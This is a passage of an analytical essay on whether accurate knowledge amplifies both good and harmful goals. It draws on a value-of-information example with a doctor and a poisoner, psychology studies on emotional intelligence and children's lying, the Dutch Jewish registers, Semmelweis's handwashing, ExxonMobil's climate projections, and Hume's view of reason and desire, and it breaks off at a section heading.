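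Many sources can't be ranked in this way. For example, one list might give the houses on a street that contain valuable jewellery, and another the houses where someone is ill. Neither list is a scrambled version of the other, and a burglar would probably prefer the first and a visiting nurse the second. Whatever someone wants, having both lists leaves them at least as well off as having only one. But a particular piece of knowledge can still be much more useful to good people than to bad ones, or the other way round.

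### A doctor and a poisoner

The calculation is easier when two people have exactly opposite goals. Suppose a patient has a 0.2 chance of being allergic to a drug. His doctor values giving him the drug at 10 if he isn't allergic, because it will cure him, and at −30 if he is. She values withholding it at 0. A poisoner who wants to harm the same patient has the same values with the signs reversed.

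| | Giving the drug if he is not allergic (0.8) | Giving the drug if he is allergic (0.2) | Expected utility without a test | Expected utility with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10 | −30 | 2 | 8 |
| Poisoner | −10 | 30 | 0 | 6 |

Without a test, the doctor gives the drug, because its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The poisoner withholds it, because giving it would be worth −2 to him. With a perfect test, the doctor gives the drug only if the patient isn't allergic, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The poisoner gives it only if the patient is allergic, which is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. The test is therefore worth 6 to each of them, since it raises the doctor's expected value from 2 to 8 and the poisoner's from 0 to 6.

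This is no accident of the numbers. Let U be the value of giving the drug, which depends on whether the patient is allergic, and write E for an average weighted by probability. Without a test, the doctor gets the larger of E(U) and 0. With a perfect test, she gets the average of whichever is larger in each case, U or 0. The larger of any number x and 0 is half of x + |x|, where |x| is the size of x without its sign. So:

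- Expected utility without a test = ½(E(U) + |E(U)|)
- Expected utility with a perfect test = ½(E(U) + E|U|)
- Gain from the test = ½(E|U| − |E(U)|)

Here E|U| is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 14, and |E(U)| is 2, so the gain is half the difference, or 6. The poisoner's U has the opposite sign in every case, but the formula uses only absolute values, so his gain is also 6.

A crude test would also help the doctor and the poisoner equally. Suppose it detects only half of allergic patients and never gives a false alarm. The doctor withholds the drug when the test is positive, and her expected utility rises from 2 to 5. The poisoner gives the drug only when the test is positive, and his rises from 0 to 3. As long as each can only give or withhold the drug, no allergy test could help the doctor more than the poisoner.

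With more options, the gains can differ. Suppose a second drug is safe for everyone and helps a little, so it is worth 5 to the doctor and −5 to the poisoner. Without a test, the doctor will now use the second drug. With a perfect test, she will use the first drug on patients who aren't allergic and the second on those who are. This strategy is worth 9, so her gain from the test falls to 4. The poisoner has no use for the safe drug, so his gain is still 6.

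If the other drug instead harms everyone, and is worth 20 to the poisoner and −20 to the doctor, the poisoner now gains less from the test than the doctor does. The poisoner can already get 20 without a test, and a perfect test raises this only to 22. The doctor will never use the harmful drug, so the test is still worth 6 to her. In both cases, the person with a good option that doesn't depend on the allergy gains less.

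Real poisoners are also rarely the exact opposites of doctors. Giving the drug to a patient who isn't allergic is worth −10 to this poisoner because he dislikes helping the patient. A poisoner who didn't care what happened if his attempt failed would give the drug to everyone, so the test would be worth nothing to him. Knowledge is more useful to people who have something to lose by being wrong, whether their goals are good or bad.

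### Knowing how to manage emotions

Blackwell's agents use everything they learn perfectly, and their goals never change. Psychologists have looked for the same pattern in real people by studying emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage one's own emotions and those of others. A popular book of the 1990s equated emotional intelligence with good character.

In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) tested whether emotional intelligence serves bad character as well as good. They focused on knowledge of how to manage emotions effectively. If this knowledge amplifies goals, kind and selfish people should differ more in their behavior the more they know.

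In the first study, people filled in a survey about their "moral identity", meaning how central being kind and compassionate to others was to their sense of themselves. They then played a game in which, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, each player chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Players who took more points had a better chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a strong moral identity were more considerate of the group, and the link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions.

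The second study looked at the opposite kind of person, the Machiavellian. University employees answered questions about how Machiavellian they were, such as whether they agreed that anyone who completely trusts others is asking for trouble, according to Government Executive's *The Dark Side of Emotional Intelligence* (2014). They also reported how they had treated their coworkers, including whether they had ever embarrassed someone in public. More Machiavellian people had treated their coworkers worse, and again the link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. Côté told the Association for Psychological Science that emotional intelligence is not the same as character.

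*Does Emotional Intelligence have a “Dark” Side?* (Davis and Nichols, 2016) reports that the second study had 252 participants, about three-quarters of them women, with an average age of 39. Overall, people who knew more about managing emotions treated their coworkers better. We would expect this if knowledge amplifies goals and most people want to get on with their coworkers, but also if knowledge about emotions tends to make people kinder. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations.

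Both studies measured what people already knew, so something that goes along with this knowledge, such as general intelligence, may explain the results. The second study also relied on people to report their own bad behaviour, and those who agree with cynical statements may be more willing than others to admit humiliating a colleague. The researchers tested behaviour differently for moral identity and Machiavellianism, so we can't compare how much the same knowledge helped each kind of person.

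It is also unclear whether the participants' knowledge was accurate. They took the MSCEIT, a test that counts an answer as right if experts or most other people would give it. This is reasonable for simple questions, but a skilled manipulator might know an effective method that most people would never think of.

### Are manipulative people good with emotions?

Later studies have found similar patterns, though less consistently. Many of them measure three "dark" traits, namely Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. (In this research, psychopathy is a matter of degree, and most people who score above average on it have no disorder.)

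For *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* (2020), Schmitt, Sindermann and colleagues surveyed 198 people in Germany and 223 in China online. Participants looked at photographs of pairs of eyes and chose which of four words best described what the person was feeling or thinking. They also rated statements about manipulating people, such as being able to use their emotional skills to make others feel guilty.

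Among German women who were good at reading eyes, the more narcissistic reported more manipulation, but narcissism had no clear link with manipulation among those who were poor at it. This combined effect of narcissism and skill explained an extra 5 per cent of the variation in the women's reported manipulation. Schmitt and colleagues found similar but borderline results for Machiavellianism in German women and psychopathy in German men. They found no such effects in China, and suggest that people in a more collectivist culture may use their emotional skills differently.

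The study tested three traits in four groups (German men, German women, Chinese men and Chinese women), which makes twelve tests. About one test in twenty looks significant by chance, so two borderline results out of twelve don't mean much. The result for narcissism was much stronger and is harder to dismiss as luck, though it appeared in only one group. Another weakness is that the manipulation questions were mostly about what people *could* do, and people who read others well may be right that they could manipulate someone if they wanted to.

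Davis and Nichols reviewed 34 articles on the harmful side of emotional intelligence. In one of the studies of ability, with 100 participants, people with higher emotional intelligence could fake emotions more convincingly and for longer, but were no better at hiding what they really felt. In one of the studies of behaviour, with 369 participants, higher emotional intelligence generally went with less of a tendency to put others in a bad mood, but this link was much weaker among disagreeable people.

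Davis and Nichols conclude that whether emotional intelligence does harm often depends on what the person is already like, which fits the amplifier claim. But we can't tell from their review how common the harm is, because they included only studies that had found a statistically significant link. They left out 14 that had discussed harmful effects without reporting a significant one.

For the most part, people with dark traits do not tend to have high emotional intelligence. Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2018) pooled 38 studies in *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits*.

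| Trait | Correlation with emotional intelligence | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.29 | 4,748 |
| Psychopathy | −0.17 | 5,725 |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | 5,297 |

In some of these studies, people rated their own emotional intelligence, often by answering questions about empathy, so callous people were bound to get lower scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism was −0.31 in studies that used tests with right and wrong answers.

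*Emotional intelligence and the dark triad* (2024) reports a similar result for 231 French managers, divided into those who were better at handling emotional problems and those who were worse. The better group scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on Machiavellianism, but the groups didn't differ reliably in psychopathy or narcissism. The paper contrasts this result with that of Côté and colleagues.

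The two results are compatible, though, because one is about how often emotional skill and Machiavellian attitudes occur together, and the other is about how people who have both behave. Similarly, poisoners might be less likely than doctors to know any pharmacology, but a poisoner who knew some would still be more dangerous than one who knew none.

A correlation of −0.29 also leaves plenty of people with both. If emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve, about 41 per cent of people who are more Machiavellian than average are still above average in emotional intelligence. (With no correlation, it would be 50 per cent.)

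The reason for the negative correlation is less clear. Perhaps understanding other people's feelings makes it harder to exploit those people, which would count against the second half of the amplifier claim. Or perhaps people who don't care about others' feelings make little effort to learn about them. The correlation doesn't help us choose between these explanations.

Some emotional skills may make people behave worse even if their goals are ordinary. In two experiments reported in *Rethinking Reappraisal*, Feinberg and colleagues (2020) had some participants control feelings of guilt by thinking about the situation differently. These participants were more likely than others to withhold valuable resources from a partner or to cheat on a work task.

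Unlike Côté's studies, these were experiments, so they give better evidence that the technique made the difference. The participants probably didn't start out with worse goals than anyone else. Most people want to get ahead but also to avoid feeling guilty, and the second desire restrains the first. A technique that gets rid of guilt removes that restraint. So a skill can favor one of people's goals over another without changing what they want, and here that left the participants' partners worse off.

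### Teaching children to understand other minds

To lie well, a person has to know both the truth and what the listener already believes and would be willing to believe. Hippias wouldn't believe someone who told him that three times seven hundred is 50, even if the speaker knew the right answer. Psychologists call the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and desires "theory of mind", and most children acquire a good deal of it between the ages of about three and five.

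In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) tested whether teaching children to understand other people's thoughts would make them deceive people. The children first played a game, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. Each child chose a favourite sticker and could keep it only by winning ten candies. In each round, the child hid a candy under one of two cups while the researcher wasn't looking. The researcher then asked where it was and took the cup the child indicated, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the wrong cup.

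The researchers selected 42 Chinese children, aged about three, who had told the truth in all ten rounds. They split them into two groups matched for intelligence, self-control and theory of mind. One group had six sessions of theory-of-mind training over about two weeks. For example, a child would see a pencil box, guess that it held pencils and find something else inside. The trainer then asked what another person would think was in the box. The other group had the same number of sessions on physical quantities.

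The children who learned about minds became better at theory-of-mind tasks and then started to deceive the researcher consistently. The others lied significantly less, and the difference lasted for more than a month. Children in both groups lied more as they went on playing, so some seem to have worked out how to deceive for themselves.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers gave the knowledge to some children and not to others. It also suggests that the children were honest at first because they didn't know how to deceive. They presumably wanted the sticker all along. If so, the training gave them a way to reach this goal without changing it.

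But the training may not have worked this way. The pencil box is a trick an adult plays on a child, and children who see several such tricks may conclude that fooling people is allowed. The children who learned about quantities probably didn't get this impression. The Association for Psychological Science notes that the experiment doesn't show which part of the training made the difference.

Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) give another reason for caution in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*. They tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that people can want different things, and that people don't know what they haven't had a chance to find out, lied more later. Understanding false beliefs, which the pencil box teaches, did not predict later lying. This makes some sense, since a child in the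 candy game only needs to grasp that the researcher wants the candy and doesn't know where it is.

Lying to win a sticker is also at most a very minor wrong in a game that nobody can win honestly. The experiment shows that understanding other minds can serve a selfish goal. It doesn't show whether the same understanding would help a child who wanted to be cruel or kind.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied kind lies in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*. Each child received a disappointing gift, such as a garbage bag or a piece of crumpled paper, from a researcher who said she had chosen it personally. She then asked how the child liked it. Some children told her they liked it but told a second researcher they didn't, which Gao and colleagues counted as a kind lie. A child scored one point for the lie and another for backing it up with a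 plausible explanation.

The experiment used 66 Chinese children, aged nine and ten, who had told the truth about their first bad present. Half of them spent four weekly sessions reading and discussing stories about what people believe and intend, while the other half read stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the first group averaged 0.81 points for kind lies and the second group averaged 0.21.

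The children became more likely to spare someone's feelings, even though the stories in the training weren't about kindness. Gao and colleagues deliberately left out a story about a white lie. They did include stories about people who trick others for their own benefit, such as a girl who gets a turn on a swing by pretending that the child on it is wanted at home, and a rich man who begs by pretending to be poor.

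Six months later, the effect had disappeared, with the groups scoring 0.38 and 0.44. The first group had also lost its advantage in understanding other people's thoughts, so the difference in kind lies appeared and disappeared along with the difference in knowledge. But the groups had different teachers, and only the first group wrote stories and did exercises on words such as "think" and "believe". Either difference might explain some of the result.

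A kind lie may also have a selfish motive; a child might say she likes a garbage bag to avoid an awkward conversation. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which training increased children's empathy but did not lead them to tell more kind lies. Perhaps the children already cared enough about other people's feelings and lacked only the understanding, or perhaps empathy has little to do with why children tell these lies.

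The two training experiments differ too much for us to compare how much knowledge helps selfish and kind goals. The children were of different ages, and the candy game is very different from the disappointing present. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a fair comparison, with a version of the hide-and-seek game in which children could lie to help someone else get a reward. Among 109 children aged three to five, those who understood false beliefs better told more of these lies.

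A 2021 review by Lee and Imuta, summarised by Gao and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison. It pooled many studies of children and found a small positive link between theory of mind and lying. The link was about as strong for lies that benefit others as for antisocial ones. Most of these studies were correlational, so they can't show that understanding other minds caused either kind of lie.

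## What happened when accurate knowledge served harmful aims and false beliefs served good ones?

The experiments on lying and emotional skill involved stickers, coworkers and points in a game. Historical cases can involve far greater harm, but they lack matched comparison groups, so it is harder to tell what difference people's beliefs made.

### The Dutch population registers

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, who ran the Dutch statistics office, described a new system that would follow every resident of the Netherlands "from cradle to grave". *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) recounts that he expected it to simplify municipal administration and help social researchers. Each resident had a personal card in a local register and had to report any change of address or marital status, according to *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009), a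 Dutch study of how much registration mattered to the Holocaust.

Germany invaded in May 1940, and the occupiers soon wanted a list naming every Jew. They first considered compiling it from the existing registers. J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official who supervised the registers, objected that the cards recorded only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, while the Germans classified people by their grandparents. Tracing everyone's ancestry through older records would take years. So in January 1941 the Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register at the town hall. Very few people failed to register, partly because many assumed that officials could easily find the information anyway. About 160,800 people registered, and the Germans counted 140,001 as "full" Jews.

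Town halls then marked these people's cards with a J and attached a small clip so that clerks could find them quickly. Lentz checked the registration forms and asked for corrections from 324 of the 526 municipalities that had sent them. In 1942 municipalities also sent lists of Jewish residents and their current addresses to the German office in charge of deportations. Most Jews either received a summons at their registered address or were at home when the police came for them.

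The Germans also used the data to catch mistakes. They exempted many Jews in mixed marriages from deportation, and 18,886 people had registered as having a non-Jewish spouse. The inspectorate found this figure implausibly high, and some people had clearly misunderstood the questions. In September 1942 everyone claiming a mixed marriage had to make a new declaration, and only about 9,500 had done so by the end of November. Tammes suggests that thousands more might have qualified for an exemption if nobody had counted them.

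From late 1940, Belgian municipalities set up a separate register of Jews. Antwerp took on 40 extra clerks and copied changes of address onto its cards every day. Belgian officials passed these changes to the German security police.

Nobody knew how many Jews lived in France, because the last census to ask about religion was in 1872. The form for registering Jews asked only married people for their address, and the official in charge of Jewish affairs suspected that about a tenth hadn't registered. Records outside Paris were often incomplete or full of typing errors, but the Paris police kept theirs up to date. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, part of an online course on the Holocaust, describes how French police used lists from French files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region in July 1942.

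Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, give the following figures for the three countries.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish population in 1940 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Number who died | 104,000 | 25,000 | 80,000 |
| Death rate | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Share of deported Jews whom local police had arrested | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |

### Did the registers make the difference?

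Seltzer and Anderson argue that the Dutch registers and identity cards played an important part in catching Jews. They note that Jews died at a far higher rate in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering.

Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, casts doubt on the point about refugees. He and Tammes had compared surviving registration lists with a memorial book of the dead. Nationally, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. Jews of other nationalities did survive more often, but they were all on the lists, so they can't have survived by avoiding registration. But the lists omit people who never registered, and Seltzer and Anderson's argument depends on those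 people.

The Belgian records also seem too good for differences in record quality to explain why the Dutch death rate was almost twice Belgium's. The French records were worse, but Tammes doubts that some missing addresses and garbled names saved many people.

Historians have offered several other explanations. Croes summarises the work of J. C. H. Blom, who stressed that committed Nazis ran the civilian administration of the Netherlands, whereas the German army governed Belgium and occupied France. The Netherlands was also crowded, had few forests to hide in, and was surrounded by Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. But Blom gave the most weight to the efficiency of Dutch officials, who kept almost complete registers.

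Griffioen and Zeller put more emphasis on deception. The German police had almost complete control of the deportations from the Netherlands, and they issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, which they later withdrew one group at a time. Many people therefore thought they were safe and didn't hide. Organised networks to hide people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the Germans had already deported most Dutch Jews. In Belgium and France such networks started earlier.

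Police cooperation alone doesn't explain the death rates. French police made by far the largest share of the arrests, yet France had the lowest death rate. One reason is that the collaborating French government in Vichy still had enough power to refuse. It stopped large-scale arrests in the autumn of 1942, after protests from the churches and pressure from the United States.

These explanations are hard to separate by comparing three countries. Griffioen and Zeller's doctoral thesis lists 35 factors that might matter, and many combinations of them would fit the three death rates equally well.

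Tammes therefore compared 21 countries and regions that Germany or its allies controlled. Where officials had registered Jews before deporting them, the death rate ranged from 18 per cent in Bulgaria to 92 per cent in Kavala, a Greek city under Bulgarian rule. On average, the death rate was higher where registration was late, partial or absent, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

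This result shows that the killers could do without registers of names and addresses, but they still needed accurate beliefs about who was Jewish and where Jews lived. In Lithuania and Ukraine, they relied on local police and neighbours to point Jews out, and many Jews lived close together. German killing squads then shot most of their victims in or near the victims' home towns.

Every Dutch municipality kept the same kind of cards and cooperated with the registration. Yet Croes reports that only 12 per cent of registered Jews survived in Winschoten, in the north-east, compared with 67 per cent in Zeist, near Utrecht. Tammes considers such differences his strongest evidence that registration didn't help the Germans. But a cause present everywhere can increase deaths everywhere without explaining why one town had more than another. Croes concludes, more carefully, that the variation refutes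 the idea that people were doomed once they had registered, and accepts that registration could have made the persecution easier.

Lists of addresses were less useful to the Nazis when Jews had already left their homes. When the SS officer Theodor Dannecker came to arrest the Jews of Rome in October 1943, he had two lists of names and a map, but rumours had been circulating for days and many people had already left or hidden. In Belgium and the Netherlands, about half the Jews who received a summons ignored it. The German police in Belgium responded with violent raids, which drove many of the remaining Jews into hiding, and after October 1942 the police mostly had to track people down one by one. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the police took thousands of people from their registered addresses in the evenings, when a curfew kept Jews at home.

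The registers and the deception probably reinforced each other. The exemptions persuaded people to stay where they were, and the police could then use the registers to find them. If the registers and the deception did reinforce each other, we can't say what share of the deaths each caused.

In Denmark the Germans had no register of Jews. According to Tammes, they raided the offices of the Jewish community in 1943 to get names and addresses, but found little because its leaders had moved their papers to public archives. The plan to arrest Denmark's 8,000 Jews then leaked. Rabbi Marcus Melchior warned people in the synagogue and asked them to spread the news, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat. More than 90 per cent of Danish Jews survived.

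### The Vienna maternity clinics

In the 1840s Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. The clinics took turns admitting patients, so a woman's clinic depended mostly on the day she arrived. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor who became an assistant in the first clinic in 1846, later published the death rates in *The Etiology, Concept, and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861). From 1841 to 1846, about 9.9 per cent of mothers died in the first clinic and about 3.9 per cent in the second.

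Most of these women died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. Many doctors blamed it on harmful influences in the air, but Semmelweis pointed out that the same air surrounded both clinics. Overcrowding couldn't explain the difference either, since the second clinic was usually more crowded, partly because women feared the first. Even women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital were less likely to get the fever than those in the first clinic.

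In March 1847 Semmelweis's friend Jakob Kolletschka died after a student accidentally cut him with a knife during an autopsy. The damage to his organs resembled what Semmelweis had seen in the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that material from corpses had killed both Kolletschka and the mothers. Doctors and students often went from dissecting bodies to examining women in labour, and washing with soap didn't remove the smell of the corpses from their hands. The midwives in the second clinic didn't dissect bodies.

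In mid-May 1847, Semmelweis made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients. The clinic's death rate fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June and 1 per cent in July.

| | First clinic (medical students) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| 1847 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Childbed fever came in waves, and the death rate fell in the second clinic too, so hand washing may not explain the whole improvement in the first. But the first clinic had been more dangerous than the second in each of the six years before 1847, and the difference disappeared in the first full year of hand washing. Since women had not chosen their clinic for medical reasons, this is strong evidence that hand washing saved many lives.

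The doctors had been trying to save their patients, and they dissected corpses partly to find out why people died. From 1784 to 1822, before the hospital's doctors routinely dissected corpses, only about 1.3 per cent of its mothers died. Good's theorem assumes that making an observation doesn't change the situation, but dissecting corpses to learn more led these doctors to infect their patients.

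Semmelweis's theory was only partly right. He thought decaying matter caused the fever, and he didn't know about the bacteria in it. At first he also thought the danger came only from corpses. Then, in October 1847, doctors examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then twelve other women without disinfecting their hands again, and eleven of the twelve died. After that he made everyone wash between patients too. His theory was accurate enough for doctors to decide when to disinfect their hands.

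Many of the people who washed their hands may not have believed Semmelweis. Students had to follow his rules even if they doubted his theory, so a change in his beliefs could change what everyone in the clinic did. Johann Klein, the head of the clinic, was not convinced, and Semmelweis lost his post in 1849. The theory was painful to accept for doctors who cared about their patients, because it implied they had killed some of them. Gustav Michaelis, who introduced chlorine washing at his clinic in Kiel, came to believe that he had infected his own cousin, and killed himself in 1848.

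### ExxonMobil's climate projections

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects all the available global warming projections that scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil recorded between 1977 and 2003. The scientists produced many of them with their own models and took others from outside research. The paper compares these projections with the temperatures measured later.

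They made this comparison in two ways. In the first, they checked whether the world had warmed as fast as a projection implied. In the second, they allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. The second is a fairer test of a climate model, because even a perfect model will predict the wrong temperature if people burn more or less fuel than its users expected.

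Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. On average they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as the projections of academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also gave the projections a "skill score", on which 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures wouldn't change. The company's projections averaged roughly 70 per cent, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

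The company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea that an ice age was coming. They predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in 2000, give or take five years, which was about right.

In public, however, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told a 1997 conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. The company also ran newspaper advertisements that described climate science as unsettled. Supran says in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) that the company's public statements exaggerated uncertainties, criticised climate models and "mythologiz[ed] global cooling". In 2017 he and Oreskes examined 187 of the company's documents and found that about 80 per cent of the internal documents and research papers acknowledged that people were warming the climate, while about 80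 per cent of the newspaper advertisements expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 paper by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong. It said its understanding of climate science "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to a news report on the University of Notre Dame's page *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. The company also pointed to a court case it won in 2019, in which the judge praised its executives and employees for being conscientious.

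The reply about the scientific community is consistent with the evidence, since the company's projections closely matched everyone else's. But it doesn't explain why the advertisements cast doubt on what most climate scientists, including the company's own, had come to think. The court case was about whether ExxonMobil had misled investors about the costs of future climate rules, and the judge said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change.

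A better defence might be that companies don't have beliefs the way people do. A scientist in New Jersey might expect two degrees of warming while the executive who approves an advertisement sincerely doubts it. This probably doesn't fully explain Exxon's advertising, because the company circulated a summary of the science to its managers in 1982. Even so, we can't tell from the accuracy of the projections what any particular executive believed.

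The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has paid for other investigations of ExxonMobil, helped fund the research, according to the university's record of the paper. Readers might therefore want an independent check of which projections Supran and colleagues included and how they judged accuracy. But the researchers published their methods, and the temperature records are public.

It is less clear how much the company gained from its accurate projections. A company that had done no research could have run the same advertisements. The projections may have alerted managers early to the possibility of rules against fossil fuels, though other scientists were publishing similar projections. A clearer example comes from the Arctic. In 2015 the Los Angeles Times reported that an ice researcher at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary had studied how warming would affect its operations there and concluded that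 less ice could make it cheaper to look for oil in the Beaufort Sea.

### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the cases by whether people had accurate beliefs about what they needed to know and whether their aim was harmful.

| | Harmful aim | Beneficial aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate belief** | Netherlands, 1942–1944: German police knew where most Jews lived, and about 74% of Jews died | Vienna, 1848: doctors disinfected their hands, and 1.3% of mothers died in the first clinic |
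| **Inaccurate or missing belief** | Denmark, 1943: German police had no register, and fewer than 10% of Jews died | Vienna, 1841–1846: doctors didn't know that they carried the infection, and 9.9% of mothers died in the first clinic |

In both columns, people with more accurate beliefs were better at achieving their aims, as the amplifier claim predicts. The Vienna comparison is much stronger evidence than the Danish-Dutch one because the hospital and the aim stayed the same, and the second clinic shows roughly what would have happened without the new rule. Denmark and the Netherlands differed in many ways besides their registers. Danish Jews could reach a neutral country by a short boat trip, and an accurate warning helped them as much as the lack of a register hindered the police. Tammes's comparison also includes places without registers where more than 90 per cent of Jews died.

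The Dutch registers are better evidence that the same knowledge can serve opposite aims. Methorst wanted the cards for administration and research, and a few years later the Germans used them to find people to kill. Seltzer and Anderson note that population records have since helped convict people of human rights abuses. In each case, different people used the records for their own purposes, so we can't tell whether having the information changed anyone's aims.

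ExxonMobil doesn't fit neatly into the table because its ultimate aim was presumably profit, which isn't harmful in itself. Its harmful aim was to keep the public uncertain about global warming so that it could go on selling oil. The company's accurate projections didn't stop it from doing this. They may have helped, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the projections were accurate.

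Part of the amplifier claim is that knowledge doesn't change final goals, and these cases test that part less well. The Viennese doctors already had a good aim, so knowledge had little room to improve it. A German policeman who learned a family's address learned almost nothing about them that might have made him want to spare them.

ExxonMobil is a fairer test because its scientists and some of its managers learned about a danger to other people. Raymond was still casting doubt on the science fifteen years after Exxon's managers received their summary. In 2009 his successor, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax. He may have come to care more about the climate, or he may have thought a tax would hurt the company less than other rules. His announcement fits both explanations, just as the factory owner's river might be clean because of the inspectors.

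Historians also notice cases like these because something terrible happened or almost happened. If a policeman read about the people on his list and quietly resigned, or an oil executive read a forecast and went to work somewhere else, he probably wouldn't appear in these accounts.

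## Can learning more facts change what an agent finally wants?

If a German policeman with a Jewish family's address had first spent a week with them, he might no longer have wanted to arrest them. Philosophers agree that facts change instrumental goals, but they disagree about whether facts can change a final goal in this way. They also disagree about whether someone who knew all the facts and still wanted to arrest the family would be making a mistake.

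The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example. A man who wants gin is about to drink a glass of petrol, believing it is gin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that on Williams's view this man has a reason not to drink it, because he would stop wanting to as soon as he realised what it was. He can reach that conclusion by a "sound deliberative route", meaning reasoning that builds on what he already believes and cares about. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives similar cases. Someone who wants to see a certain man hanged will stop wanting it on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard may reconsider on learning that lifeguards earn less than philosophers.

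The same thing can happen with goals that look wicked. Suppose the children in a village keep dying, and the villagers believe an old woman is killing them by witchcraft. They plan to drown her. Then a doctor shows them the children are dying of typhoid from the well, so they close the well and leave her alone. The villagers now behave much better, but their final goal is still to protect their children. C. S. Lewis made this point in *Mere Christianity* (1952), where he said the reason we don't execute witches is that we don't believe there are any.

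Even here, the facts don't help everyone. A neighbour who accused the woman because he wanted her land will still want it, and will look for another excuse. If the villagers learn that typhoid also spreads from person to person, they may drive a sick family out into the snow, again to protect their children.

### Hume's argument

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can correct the means people choose but can't supply their ends, which come from their passions. He divided reasoning into two kinds. The first, which includes arithmetic, deals with relations between ideas. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without that wish the total wouldn't move him to act. The second deals with causes and effects. A man can use it to work out that a berry will make him ill, but he avoids the berry only because he doesn't want to be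 ill.

Hume also argued that a passion can't be true or false, because it isn't a picture of anything. An angry man is in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. The beliefs that go with a passion can be unreasonable, such as a frightened man's belief that the thing he fears exists, but the passion itself can't be. Hume therefore accepted that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger isn't reasoning badly.

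This second argument goes too far, since anger is usually directed at someone. Hume's first argument is harder to answer. When a fact seems to give someone a new goal, we can ask why she cares about that fact and usually find something she already wanted.

Thomas Nagel replied in 1970 that a desire can accompany every action without being the original source of motivation. Suppose a woman learns that she will be living in Spain next year and starts Spanish lessons. She wants to be able to talk to people next year, but perhaps only because she has seen that she will have a reason to talk to them. If so, recognizing that reason gave her the desire. Hume's followers can say that she cared about her future all along, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show who is right.

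Hume thought that facts can change people's feelings, because a vivid idea of someone else's pain tends to turn into a similar feeling in the person who has it. In 1751 he asked whether anyone would step as readily on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement. Most people who notice the toes will walk around them. They may already have had a general wish not to hurt anyone, or only a tendency to start caring about whoever was in front of them.

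### Causing a change and requiring one

Learning certain facts may *cause* people to want different things even if those facts don't *rationally require* the change. If the facts did require it, anyone who learned them and kept the old goal would be making a mistake.

A young man sees how the animals die on his first day at a slaughterhouse and can't face meat for a month. After a year he is used to it and eats steak again, although he now knows far more about slaughter. Facts and experience caused both changes, but even a blow on the head can change what someone wants, so we can't conclude that either attitude is the reasonable one merely because facts produced it.

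Hume denied only that facts rationally require new final goals, while the amplifier claim is about what learning actually does to people. So Hume could be right and the amplifier claim false. If most people who get to know the victims of a policy come to care about them, then knowledge improves goals, even if the few who stay indifferent have made no error. Hume could also be wrong and the amplifier claim true, if reason requires everyone to care about the victims but so few people are fully reasonable that learning about them makes little difference.

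### What a fully informed person would want

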